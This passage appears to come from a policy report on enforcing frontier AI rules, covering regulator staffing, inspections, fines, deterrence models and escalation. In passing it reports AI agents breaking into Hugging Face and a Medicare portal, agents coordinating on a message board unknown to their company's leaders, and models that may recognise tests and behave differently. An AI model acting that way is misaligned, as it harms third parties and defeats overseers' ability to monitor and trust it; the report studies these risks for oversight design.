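The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Only about 40 of the office's 140 staff supervise advanced models, so that group would need to grow about fourfold. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

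A unit of forty people has a little more than one person for each company that received a letter in August. The same staff have to hold the informal dialogues, read incident reports and risk assessments, and arrange model tests. They could probably investigate one or two companies thoroughly, but not while watching all the others closely.

The office can draw on outside experts. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing, according to the European Commission. Members of the Scientific Panel can carry out evaluations, and ENISA helps with cybersecurity. But outside experts have to be independent of AI providers, which rules out many of the people who know most about training a frontier model. Experts with other jobs are also better suited to running a defined test than to monitoring a company week by week.

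Signatories of an open letter described by Uuk, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, make the related complaint that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems a better use of new staff than sending more information requests, because the office can already collect more answers than it can check.

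### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments started testing models before the EU did, and without comparable legal powers. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both had to persuade companies to let them test their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

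Voluntary access can be extensive. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers examined the company's safeguards against biological misuse, using versions and internal information that customers don't get. A company facing a hostile investigation would probably have been less helpful.

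But a company can also refuse access or grant it late. *TIME* reported in August 2025 that Google had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, although Google had signed the Seoul commitments. The institute could not fine Google or hold back the model. It also had a reason not to complain loudly, since it would need Google's goodwill for the next test.

The American arrangement was still voluntary in 2026, even after the June executive order. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models and then postponed its bill. According to Lawfare, both countries and the EU belong to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods.

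Britain's institute has weaker powers than the AI Office, but by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, over twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The simplest improvement would be for the two to share work, with the AI Office demanding access and British specialists helping to design the tests. Companies would have grounds to object if their secrets crossed a border, but sharing an agreed test doesn't require sending the model weights abroad, as Singapore's part in the Google pilot showed.

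### Making the developer prove its case

A regulator can avoid a lot of searching by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator refuses approval if the evidence is missing. The AI Act shifts the burden slightly by presuming that a model above its computing threshold carries systemic risk, so a provider that disagrees has to argue otherwise.

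The evidence in the hypothetical training run was ambiguous, so a regulator that had to prove danger would lose the case. If the developer had to prove safety instead, the ambiguity would count against it, and its engineers would have a strong reason to design a test that could settle the question.

The regulator would then depend heavily on evidence that the developer had selected. After reading enough of a company's safety arguments, officials may begin to accept its assumptions and ask only for the proof that the industry can already supply. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an authority drifts towards the interests of the firms it oversees, and it can happen without bribes or bad faith. Having a second team attack each argument would help, as would checking some of the evidence from scratch.

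### Hiring people who know where to look

Hiring someone who has worked at a frontier developer solves part of the problem with document requests, because that person knows which records exist and what staff call them. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and he had worked at OpenAI before that.

The worry is that such people may want to go back. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers.

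The two results may differ because a lawyer can impress a future employer by winning hard cases, while an examiner can please one by approving its requests. An AI inspector does some of both kinds of work. A sensible rule would bar inspectors from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. A very long wait would be a mistake because it would make recruiting harder for the AI Office, which already competes with companies that can pay far more.

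### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, usually at least two at each site. They work there every day, and the plant has to give them an office and immediate access. Federal rules forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can attend meetings, watch repairs and notice when a temporary fix has been in place for months.

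An inspector of this kind at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May 2026 and missed its importance, as the staff did. But the inspector could have asked about it without worrying about the schedule, and could have connected the May sightings to the June alert and the July outage.

The METR team at Anthropic is the closest thing AI has to resident nuclear inspectors, but its staff are guests, without an inspector's legal right to be on site. The AI Office seems interested in the idea. The registration form for the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* includes a question about applicants' experience of evaluating risks. Unlike the NRC, the EU has no general right to enforce its laws on American soil, so a company in San Francisco would have to agree to host a European inspector, perhaps as one of the binding commitments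 under Article 93.

Inspectors who spend years at a plant also start to see things the way its staff do. The NRC limits this by moving its resident inspectors after at most seven years. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked there.

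Both the people on site and NRC headquarters failed. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, in large part to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. Rotating inspectors does not prevent that sort of capture at headquarters. A written record of who agreed to the delay, and why, would at least have made the decision easier to challenge at the time.

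### Tests without warning

A company that knows when a test is coming can prepare for it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to run cleanly only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model may also recognise a test, even if nobody at the company designed it to.

The AI Office can't easily surprise a company when it uses its formal access power. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, so the company learns roughly what the testers are looking for. But nothing stops officials from buying a subscription under an ordinary name. They could then run the same questions on the public product and on the version the company supplied, and compare the answers.

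This would not work for a model that only staff use, where the equivalent is a resident inspector who asks to see that day's logs. Surprise offers some protection against capture, since an inspector has less chance to collude with a company that doesn't know about the visit. But someone still picks the date and the target, and a captured agency can avoid picking the companies it favors.

### Whom to inspect

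*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a test of whether more inspections improve compliance, covering 960 industrial plants in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the same state regulator as their earlier trial of environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they roughly doubled the rate of inspection by the regulator's own staff. The regulator normally decides which plants to visit, but the researchers had the extra visits assigned at random.

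The plants that got the extra visits improved their compliance only slightly. A 2014 working-paper version reports that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite these plants for violations, but no more likely to find extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties.

The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on plants it suspected. They estimate that half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They calculated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That ratio comes from a statistical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling the visits achieved little.

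Their first trial favoured assigning auditors at random, which stopped plants from picking a lenient one. But choosing which plants to inspect at random wasted what the regulator already knew about which ones were dirty. An AI authority could therefore choose whom to inspect based on suspicion and still assign the people who do the checking at random.

The AI Office would make poor use of its 40 people by spreading their attention evenly over 30 companies, because most of the danger is probably in a few training runs and internal models at a handful of companies. It made sense to send the August copyright letters to companies that had not answered. But if the safety letters also went mainly to companies the office wasn't talking to, it was choosing companies because they were silent, and those with the most capable models may have been talking to it the most.

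The office receives incident reports, tips from employees and complaints from businesses that build on the models, and providers must notify it when they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that reports a sudden jump in computing power, or whose former staff all describe the same problem, is a better target for inspection than one that is slow to answer letters.

A regulator needs good information to target its inspections well. The Gujarat regulator's information was poor, and the researchers estimate that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. An AI regulator's information is probably worse, because pollution can at least be observed outside the factory. It would make sense to choose a small share of inspections at random, perhaps one in ten, to find problems that targeting misses and to make it harder for officials to avoid inspecting a friendly company.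 The regulator also has to act on serious findings from these visits, since the extra inspections in Gujarat led to many citations but very little change.

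## Penalties and when they deter

An AI developer can keep breaking a rule if it earns more by doing so than an authority can take from it. The penalties in the American state laws are small relative to the wealth of the largest developers, so this will often be the case.

### The condition for deterrence

The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated an offender as someone weighing a gain against a possible loss. Suppose a company gains g by breaking a rule, and an authority punishes it with probability p by imposing a penalty F. On average, the company ends up with g − pF. If it cares only about money, it will comply only if

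pF > g

The probability p is the chance that someone notices the violation, the authority brings a case, and the case succeeds. If each step happens 80% of the time, p is only about 0.51. The condition implies that a regulator punishing one violation in ten needs a fine more than ten times the gain.

Becker's analysis suggests that a government could enforce the law more cheaply by employing fewer inspectors and imposing heavier fines, while keeping the expected fine, pF, the same. This saves money because inspectors are an expense, whereas a fine mostly transfers money from one party to another. The approach is harder to apply to frontier AI because legal maximums on fines are low and because p, the probability that a violation is punished, depends on how the regulator behaves.

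A company may comply even when pF is less than g, but for reasons other than the fine. It may fear that staff would resign over a scandal or that customers would leave, or its directors may want to obey the law.

### The maximum penalties

Under California's SB 53, the penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

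New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that amendments cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million, bringing them close to California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed for the reduction.

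Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets this as the turnover of the whole corporate group, which would prevent a company from reducing the fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The AI Act's higher maximum, 7% or €35 million, applies to prohibited AI practices and not to the duties of model providers, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows.

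The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set penalties of up to $1 million for most violations, with each day counting as a separate violation. Breaching an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes | Does each day count separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework | The penalty clause does not provide for it |
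| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same | The penalty clause does not provide for it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches of the Act, bad answers to information requests, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure | No, but duration affects the amount |
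| FRONTIER Act, reporting, audit and assessment duties (bill) | $1 million per violation | Breaches of those duties, including of the company's own framework | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | $10 million per violation | Breaches of an order | Yes |

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer earns $50 billion a year, or about $4.17 billion a month. Its framework requires a month of safety tests before it releases a new model. If it skips the tests, it reaches customers a month early and gains an extra 20% of one month's revenue, about $833 million.

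| Penalty | Total for the month | Chance of punishment needed to deter | Simultaneous violations needed if punishment is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | Impossible | 834 |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | Impossible | 28 |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | $300 million | Impossible | 3 |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | Above about 56% | 1 |

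A single California fine would equal about 0.1% of the gain. Even if the company were certain to be fined at the FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily rate, it would still come out more than $800 million ahead. The $10 million rate would not deter the company either, and it would apply only if an emergency order had required the tests. Only the EU fine is large enough to deter the company, and only if the company thinks it will more likely than not have to pay.

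The 56% also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. A fine of 1% of turnover, or $500 million, would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. The fine would have to be at least about 1.7%. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the company made under the code of practice, so it will probably reserve the maximum for flagrant cases. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

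Delay weakens the fine further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Steps such as an information request restart this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. If the company pays $1.5 billion four years after deciding to skip the tests, and could have earned 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine is worth about $1.02 billion at the time of the decision. The probability needed to deter the company rises from 56% to 81%.

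Fast growth, however, could raise the maximum fine. The Act bases the maximum on turnover in "the preceding financial year". If this means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, a company that had doubled its revenue by then would face a maximum of $3 billion.

The result depends heavily on the invented gain. Revenue isn't profit, and if half of the $833 million went on computing costs, the EU fine would deter at a probability of about 28%. But an early release might also win customers who stay for years, which would make the gain larger. The American fines fail to deter under almost any plausible assumption. Even if the gain were a tenth as large, $83 million, thirty days of fines at $1 million a day would not cover it.

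### Counting violations

Prosecutors could get a much larger total penalty by proving many violations. If p is 0.5, California prosecutors would need to prove 1,667 violations at $1 million each to deter the developer in the example. New York's penalty rises to $3 million for later violations, but even if punishment were certain, prosecutors there would need to prove 279. Under the state's original penalties they would have needed 29, which they might find in a month of skipped tests.

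The penalty clauses don't specify how to count violations. If a framework promises forty tests and the company runs none, that could be one failure to comply with the framework or forty. New York's clause also leaves open whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a court has ruled on an earlier one or can be part of the same case.

California has turned small penalties into large totals by counting each violation separately. Its consumer laws allow up to $2,500 per violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. Prosecutors would have far fewer separate acts to count against a frontier AI developer, which publishes one framework and a few reports a year.

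Daily fines deter most when a violation lasts. In the example, the company gains about $28 million for each day it skips the tests, so a fine of $1 million or $10 million a day stays below the gain throughout the month. If the violation continued after the release, for instance because the company still hadn't run the tests, a fine of $10 million a day would exceed the gain after 84 days. At $1 million a day, it would take more than two years. The deterrent effect therefore depends largely on whether a court treats a missed test as a single event or as a continuing breach.

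### The inspection game

So far p has been a fixed number. In reality, a regulator decides how often to inspect partly by guessing how often companies cheat, and companies decide whether to cheat partly by guessing how often the regulator inspects. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

In the simplest model, a developer either runs its tests or skips them, and a regulator either inspects or does not. An inspection costs the regulator c and always catches a violation in time to prevent harm. An uncaught violation does damage d, which the regulator counts as its own loss. In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first.

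| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer runs the tests** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| **Developer skips the tests** | g − F, −c | g, −d |

If the fine exceeds the gain and the damage exceeds the cost of inspecting, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the developer always complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. The developer then does better by skipping the tests, which makes inspection worthwhile, and inspection makes the developer comply again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

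For the developer to be indifferent, skipping the tests must earn nothing on average:

g − pF = 0, so p = g/F

For the regulator to be indifferent, the cost of an inspection must equal the expected damage from not inspecting. If q is the probability that the developer skips the tests, then

c = qd, so q = c/d

The fine F appears in the first formula but not in the second, so raising it reduces how often the regulator inspects but not how often the developer cheats. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million and an undetected violation does $50 million of damage. With the gain and the EU fine from the worked example, the regulator inspects 56% of the time and the developer cheats 10% of the time. If legislators double the fine to $3 billion, the regulator inspects only 28% of the time, and the developer still cheats 10% of the time.

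The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as if they were part of nature.

The result is less robust than it looks, because it assumes that the regulator gains nothing from the fine itself. If officials win praise or a bigger budget for imposing a record fine, heavier fines make them keener to inspect, and violations fall. People also don't play the equilibrium exactly. In Heiko Rauhut's laboratory test of the game, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but also to fewer thefts. So heavier fines probably reduce violations, but by less than Becker's condition suggests if the regulator inspects less in response.

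Making inspections cheaper would also reduce violations, according to the formula q = c/d. Halving the cost from $5 million to $2.5 million would halve the rate of cheating to 5%. This strengthens the case for the AI Office to agree on secure access to models in advance, since much of the cost of an inspection comes from the months of negotiation before it begins.

### Committing to an inspection rate

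A regulator can deter cheating by announcing its inspection rate before the developer acts. If the developer believes the regulator will inspect slightly more than 56% of the time, it complies, because cheating would lose money on average. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out this advantage of moving first in 1966, for inspectors checking compliance with arms control agreements.

In the example, commitment costs the regulator almost nothing. It inspects about 56% of the time either way, at an average cost of $2.8 million, but commitment eliminates the average of $2.2 million in damage it would otherwise suffer from violations it misses. Commitment also makes a heavier fine useful again, because the regulator can then prevent all the violations with fewer inspections.

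A regulator's promise to keep inspecting is hard to honor once every developer complies, because inspectors find nothing year after year and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. The regulator would be tempted to cut back quietly, and developers who suspected this would start to cheat. A statute could guard against this by setting a minimum number of inspections, protecting the budget for them, having a public lottery pick the dates, and requiring an annual count of the inspections carried out.

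Inspections still have to be frequent enough for the fine to deter. If the developer in the example could be caught only by a random visit, and the chance of a visit were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $8.3 billion, about 17% of the developer's annual turnover, to deter it. Much of the value of employee tips, incident reports and embedded evaluators is that they raise p without using the regulator's inspectors.

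### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

A company can also report its own violation, so that the regulator doesn't have to detect it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a government can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence. The government sets the penalty for a company that confesses slightly below the penalty the company would face, on average, if it kept quiet.

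Suppose the developer in the example believes it has a 60% chance of paying the $1.5 billion fine, so its expected penalty is $900 million. If the penalty for reporting itself is $890 million, it will report. It also gains nothing by breaking the rule and then confessing, because that penalty is more than the $833 million it earned. The regulator can spend its investigators' time on companies that have not reported.

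However, the discount has to fall within a narrow range. If the regulator halved the fine to $750 million for companies that confess, the developer could skip the tests, report itself the next day and keep $83 million. If the regulator reduced the fine only to $1 billion, the developer would keep quiet. With these numbers, only a reduced fine between $833 million and $900 million works, and no regulator knows g or p precisely enough to set it.

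Weak enforcement makes the problem worse. If the chance of punishment were 10%, the expected fine would be $150 million, and a company concerned only with money would not voluntarily pay more than that. The regulator could not then get both honest reports and adequate deterrence.

For many AI incidents, a regulator should prioritize getting reports over deterring with fines. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model concerns a person who knowingly chooses to commit a harmful act, but OpenAI did not decide to let its agents break into Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal. When an incident is an accident, a fast report may be worth more than the deterrent effect of a fine. A low penalty for the accident and a high one for hiding it would give the company an incentive to report it.

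Existing laws only partly encourage developers to report their own violations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act punish a failure to report, but with the same small maximum penalties as other violations, and neither law's penalty clause provides a discount for coming forward. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission weigh the gravity of a breach and the company's commitments, but sets no fixed reduction for self-reporting. EU cartel law gives a much clearer incentive, because the first member of a cartel to confess can escape the fine altogether. This works well partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer acting alone has no partner to fear, although it may fear that its employees will report it.

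No discount, however generous, can produce a report about something the company's leaders don't know, such as OpenAI's message board in June 2026.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Making a company compensate victims for all the harm it causes may deter it better than a fine, but this deterrent weakens when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a company cannot lose more than its assets, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point.

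Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company would be bankrupt after paying the first $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would refuse to buy a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society twice its cost.

Becker's advice to rely on rare but enormous fines has the same limit. A fine of $500 billion would deter this company no more than one of $200 billion. A small company reaches the limit at much smaller fines. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer that had trained a sufficiently large model, whatever its revenue, and a developer with $100 million in assets could pay $10 million a day for only ten days.

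Governments can respond by requiring companies to hold more capital or buy insurance. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one and charge them different premiums. Otherwise, a company pays the same premium however careful it is, and insurance may even make it less careful. Like regulators, AI insurers would know less than the companies do, and they would have less power than regulators to demand documents. No private insurer is likely to cover a $1 trillion loss either. For the worst risks, an authority has to require safeguards before harm happens, because nobody will be able to collect enough afterwards.

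### Tests that non-compliant companies gain nothing by taking

Fines depend on catching a company after it has broken a rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme that works earlier, in which a company must pay before a test and earn the money back through a licence. The scheme is meant to make entering the market worthwhile only for companies that meet the requirement.

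The regulator in the model can see only how a system behaves on a sample of test cases. It charges an entry fee, C, and offers a menu of licences. Each licence lets the company earn an amount that depends on the test results, up to a maximum of R. No licence may give a non-compliant company an expected income above C, but every compliant company must have at least one licence that does.

In the simplest version, a company earns R if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant company sometimes passes by luck. If it passes with probability α, its expected income is αR, so the regulator needs

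αR ≤ C

In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the maximum income was 250. A pass-or-fail test with these amounts could wrongly pass a bad company up to 6% of the time without giving it an expected profit, because 6% of 250 is 15. A good company that passed 80% of the time would expect to earn 200, or 185 after the fee.

In the worked example, an early release is worth $833 million. Under this scheme, if the test wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant models, a fee of about $42 million is enough to remove the incentive to break the rules. The fee can be much smaller than the fine because a company that fails the test also loses the income from the release. But the fee grows with the value of the licence. If the licence covered a full year's revenue of $50 billion, the fee would have to be $2.5 billion with the same test. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would lower it to $50 million, so a regulator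 with a better test can charge compliant companies much less.

The paper's main theorem shows that a design can keep out every non-compliant company and admit every compliant one only if, under the requirement being enforced, any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant distributions of test results must also be closed, which roughly means that it includes its boundary. Mathematicians call such a closed, convex set of probability distributions a credal set.

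For example, a requirement that a model average above 60 on each of two safety tests can fail this condition. Suppose model A scores 90 and 50, and model B scores 50 and 90, so neither passes. A company that sends each question to A or B at random averages 70 on both tests and passes, without improving either model. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists, where a company must meet several requirements at once, usually have this weakness. Most safety frameworks are checklists of roughly this kind.

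They demonstrated the trick with three prohibited patterns of results, which a simulated company mixed equally. The company got a profitable licence from a regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately, but not from one that tested against every possible mixture. Testing against every mixture may also exclude an honest company whose results happen to look like a mixture. The regulator can instead replace the checklist with one weighted average, but then a company can make up for a poor result on one danger with a good result on another.

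Another experiment used real image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. One model relied mostly on the background, while the other was trained with a method that discourages this shortcut. As the test cases accumulated, the second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came from the hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land.

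Classifying birds is very different from assessing a frontier model. The scheme assumes that a company knows whether it complies and that its system behaves the same way in the test as in use. The second assumption would fail if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. The danger may also come from a one-in-a-million action, which a sample of ordinary cases would probably miss. None of the laws in the penalty table charges a fee of this sort. The scheme looks most useful for requirements that a regulator can test repeatedly, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and least useful for judging whether a company has control of its agents.

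### Punishing individuals

When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders. An executive who decided to skip tests may lose nothing and may even have received a bonus for the early release. Prison is different because a company can't serve an executive's sentence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breaches an emergency order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Act would use this threat only for emergency orders. The penalty clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 101 are aimed at companies.

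Personal liability also gives executives a reason to stay uninformed if only a wilful breach is a crime, and information about dangerous models already circulates poorly inside these companies. American financial law deals with this by making chief executives certify their company's accounts, which gives them a reason to ask questions before they sign. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Convictions are still hard to get, and in 2005 a jury acquitted the first chief executive prosecuted under the law.

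Britain's Online Safety Act has a narrower version that would suit AI well. A senior manager named by the company can be criminally liable if the company ignores the regulator's request for information and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Proving that a company ignored a request is much easier than proving that its model was dangerous. The penalty would also protect the regulator's access to the information that the rest of enforcement depends on.

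### Loss of market access

Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can keep a model off its market, and that its powers apply wherever the company is headquartered. The cost of losing a market rises automatically with the company's sales. If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its $50 billion in Europe, a one-month suspension would cost it about $1.04 billion in revenue, more than it gained by skipping the tests. Unlike a fine, a suspension also stops customers from using the model while the problem remains.

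But a suspension harms customers too. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built on the model would suddenly lose it, and they would complain to the same governments that oversee the regulator. Wider use of a model therefore makes a ban more damaging to the company but also less likely. A developer might reasonably conclude that its product had become too important to withdraw. The Commission could make the threat more believable by starting with a smaller restriction, such as blocking new customers or a single dangerous feature.

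The threat of losing market access also does not deter a company that never meant to sell the model in question. For the research models behind OpenAI's incidents, an authority would have to restrict training or internal use, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would allow.

### Taking back the profits

A court can also order a company to give up what it earned by breaking the law, a remedy called disgorgement. It sounds like the natural answer to a fine that is too small, but by itself it doesn't deter. A company that keeps the gain when nobody catches it and merely returns it when somebody does will still come out ahead on average. The authority has to add a penalty F large enough that

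p(g + F) > g

If the company in the example had a 50% chance of punishment, it would have to return the $833 million and pay at least as much again.

California already ties some penalties to gain, though outside AI. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310* sets a basic maximum of $1 million and limits daily penalties for a continuing violation to $5 million in total, but if the violator made money or somebody else lost money, the penalty can rise to the amount of that gain or loss. Adding a similar clause to SB 53 would raise the maximum in the worked example from $1 million to $833 million. That would still be too low to deter violations unless punishment were certain, so legislators would do better to allow two or three times the gain.

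Someone would then have to calculate the gain. The company's accounts show what it earned in the month after the release, but not what it would have earned by releasing the model a month later. Both sides would hire economists, and the company would have better data. A percentage of turnover is a cruder measure, but a court can look up the company's turnover.

An authority can avoid the calculation by taking what the violation produced instead of money. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed from customers' photos without proper consent. For a frontier developer, losing a model that cost billions of dollars to train would be far worse than any fine in the American laws, but it would also be out of proportion to most violations, such as a late report. A court could more easily order the company to withdraw the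 model until it had run the missing tests, which would take away the month it had gained. California is also seeking court-ordered changes, among other remedies, from OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

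## Steps from advice to a shutdown order

Regulators usually begin by telling a company what is wrong and asking it to fix the problem. They rarely start with a fine, but they become stricter if the company refuses. The hard decisions are when to become stricter, and when a danger is serious enough to stop a model without first asking the company to fix it.

### Persuasion first

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave this approach its name in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because regulators use it most. Above it are warning letters, then civil penalties, then criminal charges. At the narrow top, the regulator suspends or revokes the company's licence to operate. A regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists, and moves back down when it cooperates.

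A regulator starts gently because it can't tell at first why a company broke a rule. A company that made an honest mistake will usually fix it once told about it, and punishing the company immediately would give it a reason to share less information next time. A company that broke the rule to make money will probably ignore the advice, and the regulator can then take stronger measures. If the company then complies, the regulator can reward it by returning to milder ones.

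Persuasion works better if the company believes the regulator would go all the way to the top. Suppose a developer would have to spend $300 million to do what a warning letter asks. If it refuses, it will certainly pay a $50 million fine, and with probability p the regulator will then suspend its model, which would cost it another $1 billion. In millions of dollars, the developer gives in at the warning if

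50 + 1,000p > 300

or whenever p is above 25%. A developer that puts the chance of suspension at 40% complies at once, and the regulator never has to suspend anything. If it puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose only $150 million by refusing, so the same letter fails.

The middle steps matter too. If a regulator could only send a letter or shut down a product, companies would not expect a shutdown over a late report, so they could safely ignore the letter.

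| | European Union | California | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Compliance dialogues, which can end in binding commitments | None in SB 53 | An IVO's recommendations, which the company must answer |
| Closer inspection | Information requests and tests of the model | None in SB 53 | Extra assessments whenever the government asks |
| Fines | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
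| Stopping a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None in SB 53 | Emergency order |

California's law has only one of these steps, a fine that the largest developers could easily afford. The EU has all of them, but its AI Office has so far only asked questions.

### What studies of escalation found

The best evidence that escalation works comes from American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency labels the worst repeat offenders "high priority violators" and fines them more heavily. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) that pollution damage would be 164% higher if fines did not depend on a plant's record. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

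At the lower steps, how inspectors treat people also seems to matter. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied inspections of Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved most where inspectors believed in expressing clear disapproval while treating the staff with respect. Inspectors who were merely understanding or who stigmatised the staff got worse results.

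In a more direct test, *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed businesses that Australia's competition regulator had investigated and found only partial support for the theory. One difficulty is that many companies deal with such a regulator only once or twice, which leaves little opportunity to move up and down the steps. Frontier developers are more like the polluting plants in this respect, because there are few of them and the AI Office deals with them all the time.

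The extra inspections in Gujarat, which led to many citations but little change, show what happens when a regulator uses only the lower steps.

### When one step at a time is too slow

Escalating one step at a time works only if the regulator has time to act before the harm occurs. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the higher levels. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a few days, while Anthropic and the European authorities took about four months to go from a parliamentary hearing to a test of Mythos. Some harms are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them, and no order will retrieve every copy.

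Defenders of the pyramid can accept this. Braithwaite's *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002) treats starting at the base as a presumption that strong enough reasons can override. American mine inspectors routinely start higher. If they find an imminent danger, federal law requires them to order the miners out immediately, and the owner can contest the order afterwards.

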